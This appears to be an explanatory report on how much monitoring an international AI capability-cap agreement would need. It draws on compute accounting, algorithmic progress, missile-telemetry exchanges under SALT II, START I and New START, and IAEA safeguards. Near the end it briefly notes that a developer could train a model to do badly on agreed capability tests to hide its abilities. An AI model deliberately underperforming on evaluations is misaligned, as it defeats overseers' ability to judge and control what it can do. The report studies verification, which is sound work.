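# How Much to Monitor Under an Agreement That Limits AI Capabilities

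## What an agreement to limit AI capabilities would have to check

An agreement to limit AI capabilities is a treaty, or a set of matching commitments, in which states promise not to build AI systems above some level of ability. The ability that the agreement caps or forbids is called its limited capability. Ability is hard to measure directly, so drafters often limit something easier to count, usually the size of a training run. A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. No agreement of this kind is in force, but anyone who drafts one has to decide what each side may look at to check that the other is complying.

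Suppose State A and State B agree that neither will carry out a training run larger than 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). A year later, A asks B for the research code of its leading AI company, a list of the company's staff, and the electricity records of a dozen industrial sites. B refuses on the grounds that the agreement forbids only large training runs, not writing code, hiring people or using electricity. A replies that it can't judge the cap without this information. The code would show how much ability the company gets out of each FLOP. The staff list might show that the people who know how to train large models have all left for a little-known institute. The electricity records could point to a building full of chips that is missing from B's declaration (its own report of its sites, equipment or activities).

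A and B are arguing about what A may see, and the text of the cap doesn't settle that because it only limits how large a run may be.

### Monitoring, verification and three rings of scope

Monitoring means collecting information, and verification means judging from that information whether a party is keeping the agreement. A technician who installs a camera over the door of a data centre is monitoring, while an official who concludes from a month of footage that no chips left the building is verifying. A state can monitor a great deal and verify very little if the information it collects has no bearing on the cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. Requests like A's tend to grow partly because confidence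 comes in degrees.

A and B dispute the verification scope, which is the range of sites, people, activities and data that monitors are entitled to examine. A will watch B anyway with its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools (known in arms-control treaties as national technical means), so the scope concerns only what B has to open or hand over.

The activities an agreement might monitor form three nested rings. The innermost contains only the banned act, here a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Monitors might have a declared data centre log what its chips did, then re-run a sample of the logged jobs themselves and calculate whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

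The middle ring contains the quantities that define the limit. The size of a run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by how long they run, so monitors will want chip counts, locations and hours of use, for lawful runs as well as suspicious ones. A company might declare two runs of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, each under the cap. But if the later run started from the earlier one's model, that model has had 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, and a monitor who looked only for single oversized runs would miss it.

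The outer ring contains lawful activity that yields capability data. Capability data is information that shows how strong a system or programme is or could become, whether or not the agreement bans the activity it comes from. The outer ring includes research code, staff lists and a small experiment of 10²⁰ FLOP in which researchers discover how to train the same model with half the computation. Where power records belong depends on the site. At a declared data centre they help to count chip-hours, so they belong in the middle ring, but at an aluminium smelter they describe ordinary industry.

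Some researchers already want governments to collect outer-ring data on lawful work domestically, without a treaty. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, considers the possibility that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper's signatories propose auditors inside the leading companies and compulsory reporting of the share of research that AI performs, the pace of progress and how research spending is divided.

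### What AI capability is made of

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three inputs to progress at the frontier: computation, algorithms and data. These depend on staff, who devise the algorithms and prepare the data, and on energy to run the chips. A developer who is short of one input can often use more of another instead, so a treaty can't rely on capping just one.

A developer with fewer chips can do the same amount of training by running them for longer. Analysts commonly express the size of mixed clusters in "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia H100, a chip that performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, a single H100 would need some 80 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand would need a month, and a hundred would need most of a year, which a patient government may find acceptable. Scher and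 Thiergart also warn that distributed training, in which separate data centres work on a single model, could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, so monitors may have to watch fairly small facilities.

A cap on training doesn't limit inference, which means running a trained model. Letting the model compute for longer on each question improves its answers. Better data can also make a stronger model for the same number of FLOP.

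AI systems running on chips have also begun to replace staff. GovAI cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands. This makes A's request for a staff list less useful, because a short list may soon no longer suggest a small programme.

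Energy is harder to replace, although newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, and a state that can't buy them can run more old ones and pay more for electricity. Energy use matters to monitors mainly because it can reveal large clusters, which draw a lot of power wherever they are.

### What a fixed cap permits after three years

Of all these substitutions, replacing chips with better algorithms weakens a fixed cap the most, because algorithms keep improving while the cap stays the same. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance in language models halves about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports this as a factor of 2.83 a year, and Scher and Thiergart use a rounded figure of three.

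If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes N FLOP at signing takes N/3ᵗ FLOP t years later. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in year t can therefore produce whatever would have taken 10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP at signing. The table gives the result for this rate and three others.

| Time since signing | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
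| At signing | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 year | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 4 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 3 years | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |

*What a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth, in FLOP at the efficiency of the signing date.*

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP signed in January 2025 would have ruled the model out, since its training used four times that much. If the compute needed to match it fell threefold a year, a party could have lawfully built an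 equally capable model about fifteen months later.

By the same arithmetic, breakout time, the time a party would need to reach the forbidden capability once it decided to, gets shorter each year. Suppose B keeps enough chips to reach the capability in nine months if it starts at signing. With the same chips, it would need three months if it started a year later, and one month if it started the year after that.

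The factor of three is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. A newer estimate, in an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), has a median of about ten, but individual cases range from 2 to 400 and the researchers call the method quite unreliable. There is also evidence that the rate depends on scale. According to extrapolations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, two innovations could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a new balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more at larger scale. Developers were enlarging their runs about fourfold a year in that period, so some of what looked like steady invention may have come from the increase in scale. If so, a cap that froze the size of runs would also slow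 the measured rate, and the threefold column is too pessimistic. However, the evidence stops in 2023 and covers only the initial stage of training.

So threefold a year is a reasonable working figure for algorithmic progress, but the true rate could be much higher or lower, and that uncertainty is a reason to monitor more than computation. The obvious way to keep algorithmic progress from weakening a cap is to lower the cap every year. A schedule built for threefold progress would bring a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP down to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. If the true rate were tenfold, lawful capability would still have grown 37-fold. If it were twofold, the schedule would have cut lawful capability by 70 percent and shut down work that nobody meant to forbid. To set the schedule properly, the parties need to know how fast algorithms are improving inside each other's laboratories, where much of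 the best work goes unpublished. Even an agreement that limits only FLOP therefore requires some capability data about lawful research.

### What B stands to lose

B's reasons for refusing are at least as strong. The first is that A's inspectors would learn some collateral information from the code, meaning secrets that a monitor doesn't need for judging compliance. In most industries that would do commercial harm, but here it can defeat the purpose of the agreement. Unlike an inspector who has looked at a missile, one who has read and understood a training method can take it home with him. If the method cuts the necessary computation to a third, A gains a year of average progress toward the capability that both states promised to limit.

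The other requests also carry risks. A could use a list of B's best researchers to recruit or blackmail them, and electricity records from a dozen sites may reveal something about weapons plants. The more lawful activity A can see, such as people changing jobs or factories adding night shifts, the more B will have to explain, which will cost some money and weaken trust.

Advocates of strict limits concede much of this. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their own draft. Scher and Thiergart expect monitoring of computation alone to be politically difficult because of the access it requires, and asking for code as well would add to the difficulty. States can also decline to sign. If B's legislature rejects a thorough agreement, B remains free to train whatever it likes, so a modest agreement that lets inspectors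 count chips would limit more than a thorough one that B never joins.

Negotiators can make checks less intrusive. Under managed access, inspectors follow rules that let the host protect its secrets but still allow a check on compliance. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request, can replace permanent surveillance. Some technical methods don't require access to secrets. Scher and Thiergart favour a limit on how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. It would be tight enough to hinder distributed training but loose enough for a chatbot to send its replies, and inspectors could enforce it without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart judge, though, that the vast majority of the methods they survey still need years of development.

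This suggests that A and B should ask what each request would prove about the cap that less intrusive data would not. The power records probably pass this test, perhaps as monthly totals. The raw code probably does not, but A might get most of what it needs from a tested figure for how much computation the company's methods save.

### Where politics stands in December 2026

The dispute between A and B remains hypothetical because the governments that matter most haven't agreed to any cap. US President Donald Trump openly opposes one. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

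The day after that speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life, and the United States would seek international agreements with the same aims.

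The bill has remained in committee since its introduction in September, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December and intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Townhall's *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) points out that Trump can still veto it.

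The bill lists six "precursor" traits, any one of which would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and argues that by the sponsors' own description the leading companies' current models already have it. An inspector can check the 10²⁵ threshold by counting chips and hours, but to check whether a system can automate research, the department would need test results and records of how a company's researchers spend their days. Under a plain FLOP cap, this would be data about lawful work, but under this bill it would be evidence of a crime, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. A company that now publishes the share of its research done by AI would therefore have a strong reason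 to stop.

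## Missile test data under SALT II, START I and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union had a version of A and B's argument over long-range missiles. Their treaties allowed both sides to keep testing such missiles in flight. But a missile in flight sends down measurements by radio, known as telemetry, that show how much it can carry, which was one of the things the treaties limited. Negotiators had to decide how much of this telemetry the other side could read, and they decided differently in 1979, 1991 and 2010.

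### What a missile gives away in flight

During a test flight, instruments in the missile radio acceleration, pressures, temperatures and fuel flow to engineers on the ground. Anyone with an antenna in the right place can record the same signal. Brandwein's *Telemetry Analysis*, a once-secret CIA article released in 1994, explains how American analysts interpreted these signals from Soviet tests. They had no list of what each channel measured and no factors for converting a trace into pounds or degrees. They also usually missed the start of the flight, because the launch pad was below their horizon.

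Analysts used physics to work out which measurement each channel carried. If a rocket stage has constant thrust and burns fuel at a constant rate, its acceleration a (in multiples of gravity) at time t after ignition follows the equation a(K₁ − t) = K₂, where K₁ is the stage's starting weight divided by the rate at which it burns fuel, and K₂ is its thrust divided by the same rate. The acceleration rises along a hyperbola as the missile burns fuel and gets lighter, so a trace with that shape is probably from the accelerometer.

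Even an uncalibrated curve gives a ratio of weights. In Brandwein's example, the second stage ignites at 105 seconds and shuts down at 250. If it had kept burning, the curve would have reached infinity at 308 seconds, when the calculated weight falls to zero. The stage burned for 145 seconds and shut down 58 seconds before that point, so the payload and empty stage together weighed 58/145, or 40 percent, as much as the fuel burned. The payload alone must have weighed less than that. Analysts could also get a tank's diameter from the rate at which the fuel sloshed in it.

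Warheads are even easier to detect in the test data. Many missiles carry several, each inside a reentry vehicle, the casing that protects it on the way down. A small powered platform, which the treaties call a self-contained dispensing mechanism, releases them one after another. Suppose the platform's engine pushes with a constant 4,800 newtons and burns a negligible amount of fuel between releases. Since force = mass × acceleration, the total mass of the platform and its load at any moment is 4,800 divided by the acceleration.

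| Moment | Acceleration (m/s²) | Remaining mass (kg) | Mass just released (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 2.0 | 2,400 | – |
| After the first | 2.4 | 2,000 | 400 |
| After the second | 3.0 | 1,600 | 400 |
| After the third | 4.0 | 1,200 | 400 |

*An invented missile with three warheads of equal weight.*

Each of the three jumps in acceleration marks a release of 400 kg. The 2,400 kg in the first row is the missile's throw-weight, the combined weight of its reentry vehicles, its dispensing mechanism and any decoys. An analyst who doesn't know the thrust can still count the jumps and calculate that the first release removed a sixth of the mass. But the analyst can't tell a warhead from a decoy of the same weight by acceleration alone.

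### SALT II and the relevance test

US President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. Many of its limits concerned what a missile could do. Each side could introduce one new type of light intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from that of the existing type, or if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant. Another rule required the warhead of certain existing single-warhead missiles to make up at least half the throw-weight, which made it harder to build a missile with one light warhead and use the spare capacity to add more later. The treaty also limited how many release manoeuvres a missile could perform in a test, including manoeuvres that released nothing. Satellite photographs could show a missile's length,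 but the other side needed data from its flights to estimate its throw-weight.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would admit inspectors. Both relied on national technical means, which are a state's own equipment for observing another from outside. In the SALT agreements of 1972, each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or conceal its own forces in ways that would impede them. The 1972 texts did not specify what would count as impeding, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The rule protects what a state can already see or hear with its own equipment, but doesn't entitle it to receive data from the other side. SALT II expressly applied the rule to tests, and the negotiators then had to settle whether encoding a radio signal was a form of concealment.

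The SALT II text, which the American Presidency Project publishes as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, left each party "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information during testing, including its encryption". But it barred deliberate denial of that information "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The tester therefore had to leave a channel readable only if the other side needed it to judge compliance. The treaty does not list such channels, so, as the Congressional Research Service points out, the country conducting the test decided which ones to leave readable.

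Both governments had reasons to keep the wording vague. According to *SALT Shakers*, a Reagan-era article in the CIA's files, both preferred to protect their right to encrypt, and the United States couldn't have negotiated anything more specific without disclosing its intelligence capabilities. For example, asking for the channel that recorded pressure in a particular pump would have shown Soviet engineers which signals American antennas could pick up and interpret. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Soviets had argued that test data weren't essential for checking the limits on new ICBMs, while the Americans were unwilling to reveal all of their own test data.

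### The SS-25

This wording led to a dispute in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union tested two ICBMs, the SS-24 and the SS-25, that Washington considered new. Soviet officials said that the SS-25 was only a modernised SS-13. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (December 1985) concluded from nearly three years of tests that the SS-25 was a prohibited second new type. The US arms control agency put the SS-25's throw-weight at 50 percent above the SS-13's, according to *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, another article in the CIA's files. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the older missile and overestimated the newer one, but his government would not disclose the specifications of either.

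Akhromeyev's reply is hard to dismiss on arithmetic alone. On a scale where the American estimates were 100 for the SS-13 and 150 for the SS-25, true figures of 120 and 126 would have put the SS-25 within the 5 percent limit. Each estimate would then have been off by less than a fifth of the true figure. Two errors of that size in opposite directions would be unlucky, but the Los Angeles Times reported that US intelligence admitted its data on the SS-13 were spotty. Even perfect telemetry from the SS-25 would not have settled the matter without better data on the SS-13.

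The White House also charged that even if the SS-25 was an existing type, its single warhead was too light for its throw-weight and broke the 50 percent rule. Soviet officials attributed the warhead's low share of the throw-weight to a package of test instruments on board.

The third charge was that Soviet encryption during these tests deliberately impeded verification. This is hard to reconcile with the first charge, because the same document called the evidence on the SS-25's type convincing. If analysts could measure the throw-weight despite the encryption, it is unclear what the encryption had prevented. It may have made their estimate less certain or hidden data that bore on another limit. To prove that, American officials would have had to reveal which channels they could read and which they couldn't, a problem for any side that complained under the relevance test.

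The United States never ratified SALT II, so the treaty was a political commitment. President Ronald Reagan abandoned it in 1986. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, he cited the SS-25, the Soviet encryption of missile test data, and the fact that the Soviets had more delivery vehicles than the treaty allowed.

### START I and near-complete disclosure

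START I, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, largely removed the tester's discretion. With a few exceptions, a party had to broadcast its telemetry unencrypted in every flight test of an ICBM or a submarine-launched missile, and then send the other side tapes of the whole signal. The deadline was originally 50 days after the test, and the amended text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information* extends it to 65. Within the same period the tester had to provide "interpretive data" on how the signal was laid out and encoded. It also had to provide an acceleration profile for the whole missile, with at least five readings a second and a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared, which is a quarter of the smallest jump in the table above.

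This regime kept a relevance test. The testing side had to name channels and supply conversion factors only where the other side needed them to work out the acceleration of the stages and the dispensing mechanism, when these separated, and when the reentry vehicles were released. The other side therefore received nearly the whole signal, with labels for only part of it. Unlike in SALT II, the two governments listed the relevant quantities before the tests took place, so neither had to reveal in a dispute what it could intercept.

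The labelled channels match the treaty's limits quite closely. START I capped each side's total throw-weight, according to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*. It also banned new heavy ICBMs and any increase in the throw-weight of the existing one, the Soviet SS-18. "Heavy" meant a launch-weight above 106,000 kg or a throw-weight above 4,350 kg, according to a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the treaty. No party could test a missile with more than ten reentry vehicles, or with more warheads than the treaty attributed to that type. According to the official American commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the acceleration profile was meant to help analyse throw-weight and count real and simulated releases.

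The exceptions were narrow:

- **Encryption.** A party could encrypt in tests of retired or former types, and in up to two tests a year of one current type. Even then it could encrypt only signals from the front section after this had separated, and never those about the stages or the dispensing mechanism.
- **Recording on board.** A party could record a reentry vehicle's measurements instead of broadcasting them while hot, electrically charged air around the vehicle blocked radio signals anyway. The American Minuteman II could do so throughout its flight because its designers had built it that way and changing it would have been expensive.

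The rules also did not require a party to make any particular measurement, and a party that had measured nothing useful could base its acceleration profile on engineering estimates. According to the American commentary, this was unlikely, and it is hard to see how a country could develop a missile without measuring its acceleration.

Forged tapes were a more serious possibility, but the receiving side could compare a tape with what its own antennas had recorded. For the period when radio couldn't get through, the tester had to broadcast, when possible, the reentry vehicle's measurements from before and after, along with some of those recorded during it. The commentary says these broadcasts helped the other side verify that the tapes were authentic.

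Disclosure on this scale took a lot of continuing work. Each government supplied the other with equipment to play the tapes and, on request, training and spare parts. The U.S. Department of Defense lists 55 later agreements under START I, eight of which have titles about telemetry tapes, data or equipment. An annex to the protocol, the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, barred each government from publishing the data the other had sent.

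### New START and data without a limit to check

New START, which replaced START I in 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. It didn't limit throw-weight, so it hardly needed telemetry. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported during the talks that Russian negotiators also said they should no longer have to share telemetry, because Russia was building new missiles and the United States wasn't. Equal sharing rules would therefore have revealed much more about Russia's missiles than about American ones.

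The Center agreed that a treaty with simpler limits could work with simpler data, though it expected the intelligence agencies to want the old exchange. Several senators, most of them Republicans, also wanted it, and the Obama administration needed their votes. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes between the intelligence value of information and its verification value. From a new Russian missile's telemetry, the United States would have learned a good deal about the missile but very little about whether Russia had more than 1,550 warheads.

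The New START compromise kept the telemetry exchange but removed most of its content. By mutual agreement, the two sides would share telemetry on an equal number of launches, at most five each a year. Under the treaty's telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, a party could not encrypt telemetry from a launch it meant to offer for exchange, but for every other launch it could use "any method of denying access". The parties did not exchange data from reentry vehicles. They supplied the layout and encoding of the signal, but the annex does not require the conversion factors or acceleration profile that START I required. A recipient would have had to work out which channel carried which measurement, much as Brandwein's colleagues once did, although with a complete recording and fifteen years of START I data for comparison.

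The testing country also chose which launches to share data from. Early in the treaty's life, The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, complained that the two governments had agreed to only one exchange for the year. It predicted that Russia would share data from ageing missiles and encrypt tests of new ones. This was a guess, but the annex would have allowed Russia to do so.

When the Senate consented to ratification of New START in December 2010, it required the president to report every year on how much telemetry either side had encrypted and how useful the exchanges had been. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024 contained little on either point. Russia had announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, and it refused to meet in the commission that set how many launches the exchanges would cover, so no exchange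 took place in 2024.

The same report concludes that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. It lists what American officials lacked when they tried to judge this: twice-yearly warhead declarations, inspections of deployed missiles, and notices of missiles moving in and out of service. The list may not be exhaustive, but it omits telemetry, as one would expect if the telemetry exchange had served mainly to provide intelligence and build goodwill.

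New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending its ban on interfering with national technical means. President Trump said that day that the United States should negotiate a new treaty rather than extend the old one. Russia said on 11 February that it would keep to New START's main limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The paper mentions a political promise not to interfere with monitoring as one thing governments could still agree on without a treaty.

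### Are training logs like telemetry?

The closest equivalents to missile telemetry in AI are training logs, which record the computation a run uses and how its errors fall, and evaluation results, which are a model's scores on tests of ability. Developers produce both for their own purposes during lawful work, as missile engineers do, and both reveal a lot about capability.

START I's method would carry over fairly well. States A and B could agree at signing on a few facts that each side must report and explain for every large run, such as its total FLOP, whether it started from an earlier model, and the finished model's scores on agreed tests. The second item would expose a developer who split an oversized run into two lawful ones. The SS-25 case is also a reason to test some reference models when the agreement begins, because a rule that forbids models much stronger than today's can't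 be enforced unless someone has measured today's properly.

The comparison with missile tests is weaker for detecting deception. A missile broadcasts its telemetry across borders, but a training log stays on a server, so A would have no signal to intercept and a ban on encryption or interference would not help it. B would have to hand over the logs, and A, with no recording of its own to compare them with, would need some other check, perhaps against records of chip use. Radar and satellites can detect missile launches, which makes a missing tape easy to notice. A laboratory can start a training run without anyone outside knowing, and then A can't tell that a log is missing.

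AI also has no equivalent of force = mass × acceleration. Training error measures how well a model predicts its data, and no known law converts that into an ability to design weapons or do research. Evaluations measure such abilities more directly, but scores depend on how testers prompt a model and how long they let it compute, and B could train a model to do badly on the agreed tests. Missile designers can also understate what a missile can carry by testing it with a light payload. But a general would hesitate to rely on a heavier payload that had never flown, while a developer could use a model's hidden abilities immediately.

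Finally, Moscow could use an acceleration profile to work out how much an American missile could lift, but not how to build one. A full training log, however, could reveal the training method itself. B would therefore have good reason to send only the agreed totals, which would leave A with even less evidence for checking them.

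## Nuclear safeguards: from counting material to monitoring research and factories

The missile treaties bound two states that already had the weapons, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. These states may still run reactors and enrich uranium, but a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, therefore spend most of their time monitoring lawful industry. Their checks, known as safeguards, were narrow in scope at first. That approach failed in Iraq, and governments have argued ever since about how far to widen the checks.

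### Counting declared material

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153, is the model for safeguards agreements under the NPT. The aim of these safeguards is to detect in good time any diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

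The main method is stocktaking. A plant's operator divides it into areas, records everything that enters or leaves each one, and periodically measures what is there. Suppose an area starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships out 990 kg. According to the records, 210 kg should remain, but the operator measures 207 kg. The 3 kg difference is called "material unaccounted for".

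The missing 3 kg may not be a sign of theft, because plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error. If the error on the whole balance has a standard deviation of 4 kg, inspectors who accept one false alarm in twenty years without theft can't react to a gap below about 6.6 kg. They would then miss a theft of 8 kg about one time in three. Seals and cameras partly make up for this weakness.

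INFCIRC/153 focuses inspections on nuclear material. The IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs, and routine inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points". The fuller text published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) limits routine inspection of a reactor to a sixth of a "man-year", or 50 inspector-days, annually. Safeguards do not apply to uranium mines. A state can also ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially secret process, so that inspectors measure the material entering and leaving without seeing the process itself. An AI agreement could use the same arrangement for a cluster of chips.

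West Germany and Japan, which had nuclear industries to protect, had pressed for limits of this kind in the negotiations. In suspicious cases, the IAEA can carry out a special inspection, which can go beyond the agreed points. But it must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access, or take the dispute to its Board of Governors, the 35 governments that oversee its work.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

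Iraq had accepted safeguards and passed its inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. It mostly used electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and abandoned. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

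The accounts of declared material had been correct but incomplete. Part of what Iraq did was not yet a breach, because at the time a state normally had to describe a new plant to the IAEA only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Iraq could lawfully build separators and the halls to house them without telling anyone, as long as it kept uranium out.

Iraq also planned to divert declared material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it started a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel between inspections, but wartime bombing interrupted the work. Regular counts would have revealed the loss, but perhaps too late to do anything about it. Inspectors learned of the plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected.

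A second case came in 1992, when IAEA chemists found that North Korea's plutonium samples didn't match its account of how it had made the plutonium. Accounting had revealed the discrepancy, but North Korea refused the IAEA's request for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. The IAEA concluded from both cases that effective verification must also look for undeclared material and activities.

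### The Additional Protocol, by article

Governments agreed on a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts it must report more of its activities and open more sites to inspectors. Most of the activities it adds are lawful, and many involve no nuclear material. They matter because they determine breakout time, as a calculation for centrifuges shows. Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235, and a centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate out the heavier uranium-238. Analysts measure this effort in separative work units, and the table assumes that a basic centrifuge does one unit a year.

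| Starting material for one bomb | Work needed | 5,000 basic centrifuges | 10,000 basic centrifuges | 5,000 centrifuges, five times as capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium | 5,400 units | 391 days | 196 days | 78 days |
| 840 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67% | 1,460 units | 106 days | 53 days | 21 days |
| 44 kg of uranium enriched to 60% | 77 units | 6 days | 3 days | 1 day |

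*Time to produce 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment, leaving out the time to rearrange the centrifuges and build the bomb. Calculated from the standard enrichment equations.*

If a state has declared everything, inspectors can use material accounting under INFCIRC/153 to determine which row it is in. They learn little from the accounting about which column it is in, because that depends on the number and quality of the machines.

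**Research without nuclear material.** Engineers can develop a better centrifuge without uranium by spinning it empty or with a harmless gas. Making it five times as capable would cut breakout time by four-fifths. Article 2.a(i) therefore requires the state to give a general description and the location of fuel-cycle research that it funds, authorises or controls. Article 2.b(i) requires it to make "every reasonable effort" to do the same for private research on enrichment and reprocessing. Basic and theoretical science is exempt.

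**Manufacturing (Article 2.a(iv)).** The state reports the scale of operations at each site where companies make certain items, such as centrifuge rotor tubes. A factory's output limits how many centrifuges the state can have, including any it has hidden. The items are listed in an annex, which the Board of Governors can amend on expert advice with four months' notice, much faster than renegotiating a treaty. An AI agreement would need a similarly quick way to add new kinds of chip.

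Article 2.a(v) of the protocol requires the state to report the location, status and estimated capacity of each uranium mine, along with total national production. A secret enrichment plant needs unrecorded uranium, and ore is the obvious source. The reports are deliberately rough, and the protocol requires no detailed accounting for mines. It also sets a general reporting threshold of ten tonnes for stocks of less refined uranium, although six tonnes would be enough for a bomb.

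**Ten-year plans (Article 2.a(x)).** The state describes its officially approved plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next decade. These plans help inspectors foresee when breakout time might shrink and spot purchases that fit no declared project, but they can't show that a state is cheating today.

**Access (Articles 4 to 7).** Inspectors can visit a declared site or mine with 24 hours' notice. While at a site, they can ask to enter any other building there with two hours' notice, which would have helped at Tuwaitha. They can ask to take environmental samples at any location. However, they can visit research centres and factories outside nuclear sites only to resolve a question or inconsistency, and a state that can't provide access must try to satisfy them another way. The host can request managed access to protect commercial secrets, as chemical plants can under the Chemical Weapons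 Convention.

The protocol bars the IAEA from checking all this information "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors compare declarations with one another and with outside evidence, then visit selectively. The new information is therefore less conclusive than a plutonium balance. For example, an undeclared rotor factory gives inspectors a reason to ask questions but proves little by itself.

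The protocol was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The center's list omits Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, and Iran has signed the protocol but never ratified it. Each state consented separately, which made the wider scope legitimate but let states that disliked it stay out.

### May inspectors use everything they know?

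With more information, the IAEA began to assess each state as a whole. Under its State-level concept, analysts identify every plausible route a state could take to acquire material for a weapon, consider how quickly it could complete each one, and plan inspections around the most important steps. They draw on declarations, inspection results, scientific papers, trade data, commercial satellite images and information from other governments.

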